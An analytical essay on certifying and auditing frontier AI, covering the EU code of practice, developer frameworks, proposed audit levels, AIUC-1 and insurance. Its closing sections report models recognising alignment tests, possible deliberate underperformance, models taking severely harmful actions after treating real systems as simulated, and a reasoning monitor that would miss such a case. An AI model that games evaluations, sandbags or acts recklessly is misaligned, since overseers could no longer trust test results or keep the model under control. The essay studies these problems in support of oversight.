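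The EU has a code of practice in place of a standard. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A provider may use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but under the Act only standards give a presumption of conformity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

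The safety chapter is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about which dangers a developer must consider. It names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. The developer must write a safety framework, evaluate each covered model and report the results to the EU's AI Office. It must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

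The developer still sets the risk levels at which it will take further precautions or hold a model back. The AI Office can object, which is an important difference from a voluntary certificate, but there is no common pass mark.

Developers were writing such frameworks before the code existed. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), for example, sorts behaviours into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with both good and bad uses. It refers to ISO/IEC 42001 among several outside sources. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and lets the state seek a fine if they break it.

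A reviewer who checks a developer against its framework applies rules that the developer wrote. The review is still worthwhile if the rules are precise. If a framework requires a test for help with biological weapons before every major release, a reviewer can check whether the test was done. But if it requires testing "where appropriate", the developer can defend almost any decision. A legal penalty for breaking the rules therefore gives a cautious developer a reason to write vague ones.

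Brundage and colleagues compared the subjects that company policies, American state laws and the EU code include:

| Risk | Company policies | California's and New York's laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Social effects, such as emotional dependence on AI | Partly | Not included | Partly |

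Information security is the only area that company policies cover fully, and it is also the subject of the developers' most common certificates. "Fully" refers to the subjects the policies include, not to whether the precautions are strong enough.

### A deeper kind of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts with access to confidential information would verify a developer's claims and assess its systems and practices. They define four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an auditor could see.

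| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can examine | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through its API, some internal information, a few interviews | Yes, with early examples |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer | One or more systems in more depth, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
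| 3, high | Several years | All models and any area of concern, with more continuous monitoring | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company to detect active deception | Not yet |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage to be one of the first examples at level 1.

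The proposal's main advantage over existing certificates is that it starts from the whole company. An accurate audit of a company's best-known product can still understate the overall risk if the company uses a more dangerous model internally. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, for example when a developer connects a safe chat model to tools that let it act for hours without supervision.

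A new tool or a looser filter can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, even if the underlying model stays the same. Under the proposal, auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. They would review governance periodically and after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing features automatically. A buyer reading such a certificate could see, for example, that the developer had added web access in March and that the January findings no longer applied.

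It is hard to say whether such an audit would have prevented the 2026 incidents. At level 1, auditors concentrate on one system and might never see a partner's test environment. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations, so they might have noticed the open connection, but only if the sample included an affected exercise.

Under the proposal, auditors would check a company against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, all of which can omit a new danger. They could also set their own measures, but this helps only if they know more than the committees do. Most of the evidence for the proposal comes from other industries, including failures such as Enron, whose auditors approved misleading accounts. Nobody has compared audited and unaudited AI developers to see which have fewer incidents.

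Brundage, one of the proposal's authors, works for AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier auditing. Other authors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which already test or assess AI and could gain work if the proposal is adopted. It recommends disclosing financial ties, limiting moves between auditors and developers, and researching ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. These safeguards should apply to its supporters' organisations too.

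### Licensed verifiers and a quarterly standard

American legislators have considered creating a market for outside checks. The VET AI Act, which Senator John Hickenlooper introduced in 2024, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for independent evaluators. California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. It would also have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage.

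Licensed bodies could update their requirements without waiting for legislators or an international vote. But if a developer could choose among them, it would have the same reason to look for a lenient one as vendors have under the Common Criteria. The legal defence would make this worse, because the people most at risk from a lax certificate would also find it harder to sue. A regulator could counter this by assigning verifiers to developers and removing the defence when a developer hid a known danger. A staff member at Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted independent verifiers, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

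The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already revises AIUC-1, its private standard for AI agents, every quarter, a much shorter cycle than ISO's. At the doubling time METR estimated in November, the length of task that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between revisions, compared with about 1,000 over three years.

Revising the standard quickly reduces only part of the lag. A company that AIUC's auditors certified in January may by December hold a certificate for text that AIUC has revised three times, so a buyer still has to ask which version applies. The standard is for agents that businesses deploy, so it could help an insurer judge a customer-service agent, but it is not designed to show whether a frontier developer trains and tests its models safely.

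AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents. To the extent that it bears the cost of claims, it has a reason to keep the standard strict, but a strict standard also means fewer certified customers to insure. Insurance also gives little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, since policies limit what the insurer pays. If the limit is $50 million, a $10 billion loss costs the insurer no more than a $50 million loss. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for AIUC, cite its standard as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Buyers should look for evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses, which AIUC will be well placed to collect.

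### Could tests of the model replace process audits?

A sceptical customer might prefer to ignore a developer's procedures and ask a laboratory to test the model. This works for many products, such as locks, because they cannot detect that they are being tested. It fails if the product behaves differently under test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, so the cars passed, but regulators learned little about their emissions on the road.

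An AI model might do something similar even if nobody programmed it to. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes a test of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

This does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. But it reduces what a good result can prove. If n independent trials produce no harmful act, the highest rate of harmful acts that is consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

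highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

For 1,000 trials, the limit is 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 trials show how it acts without that suspicion, and the limit for that situation rises to 7.2%. The problem would be smaller if the model were equally suspicious in ordinary use, because the tests would then resemble those conditions. A laboratory would need records from real use to find out whether it is.

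A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. Anthropic recreated the conditions of one incident and found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for the real internet. But in the original incidents, models had treated real systems as simulated, so a developer cannot assume that a model that acts recklessly in a simulation would be careful outside it.

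Tests are more reliable for some properties than for others. A model that completes a difficult hacking exercise clearly has the ability, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a model might underperform deliberately. Claims about how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations are the hardest to certify.

Safeguards are easier to test because a laboratory can replay recorded events through them, and the behaviour in a recording cannot change in response to signs of a test. Anthropic did this with three of the incidents. Its filters against cyber misuse would have blocked all three, and the filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the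 surroundings as simulated. A certificate could name the safeguard, its version and the recordings it passed, though the laboratory would have to keep adding new recordings.

Process auditors would still have work to do even if products were tested thoroughly. Someone had to check the network in the partner's environment before the test began. Testing the model more often would not have closed the internet connection, and each extra exercise there would have exposed outside organisations to the same risk.
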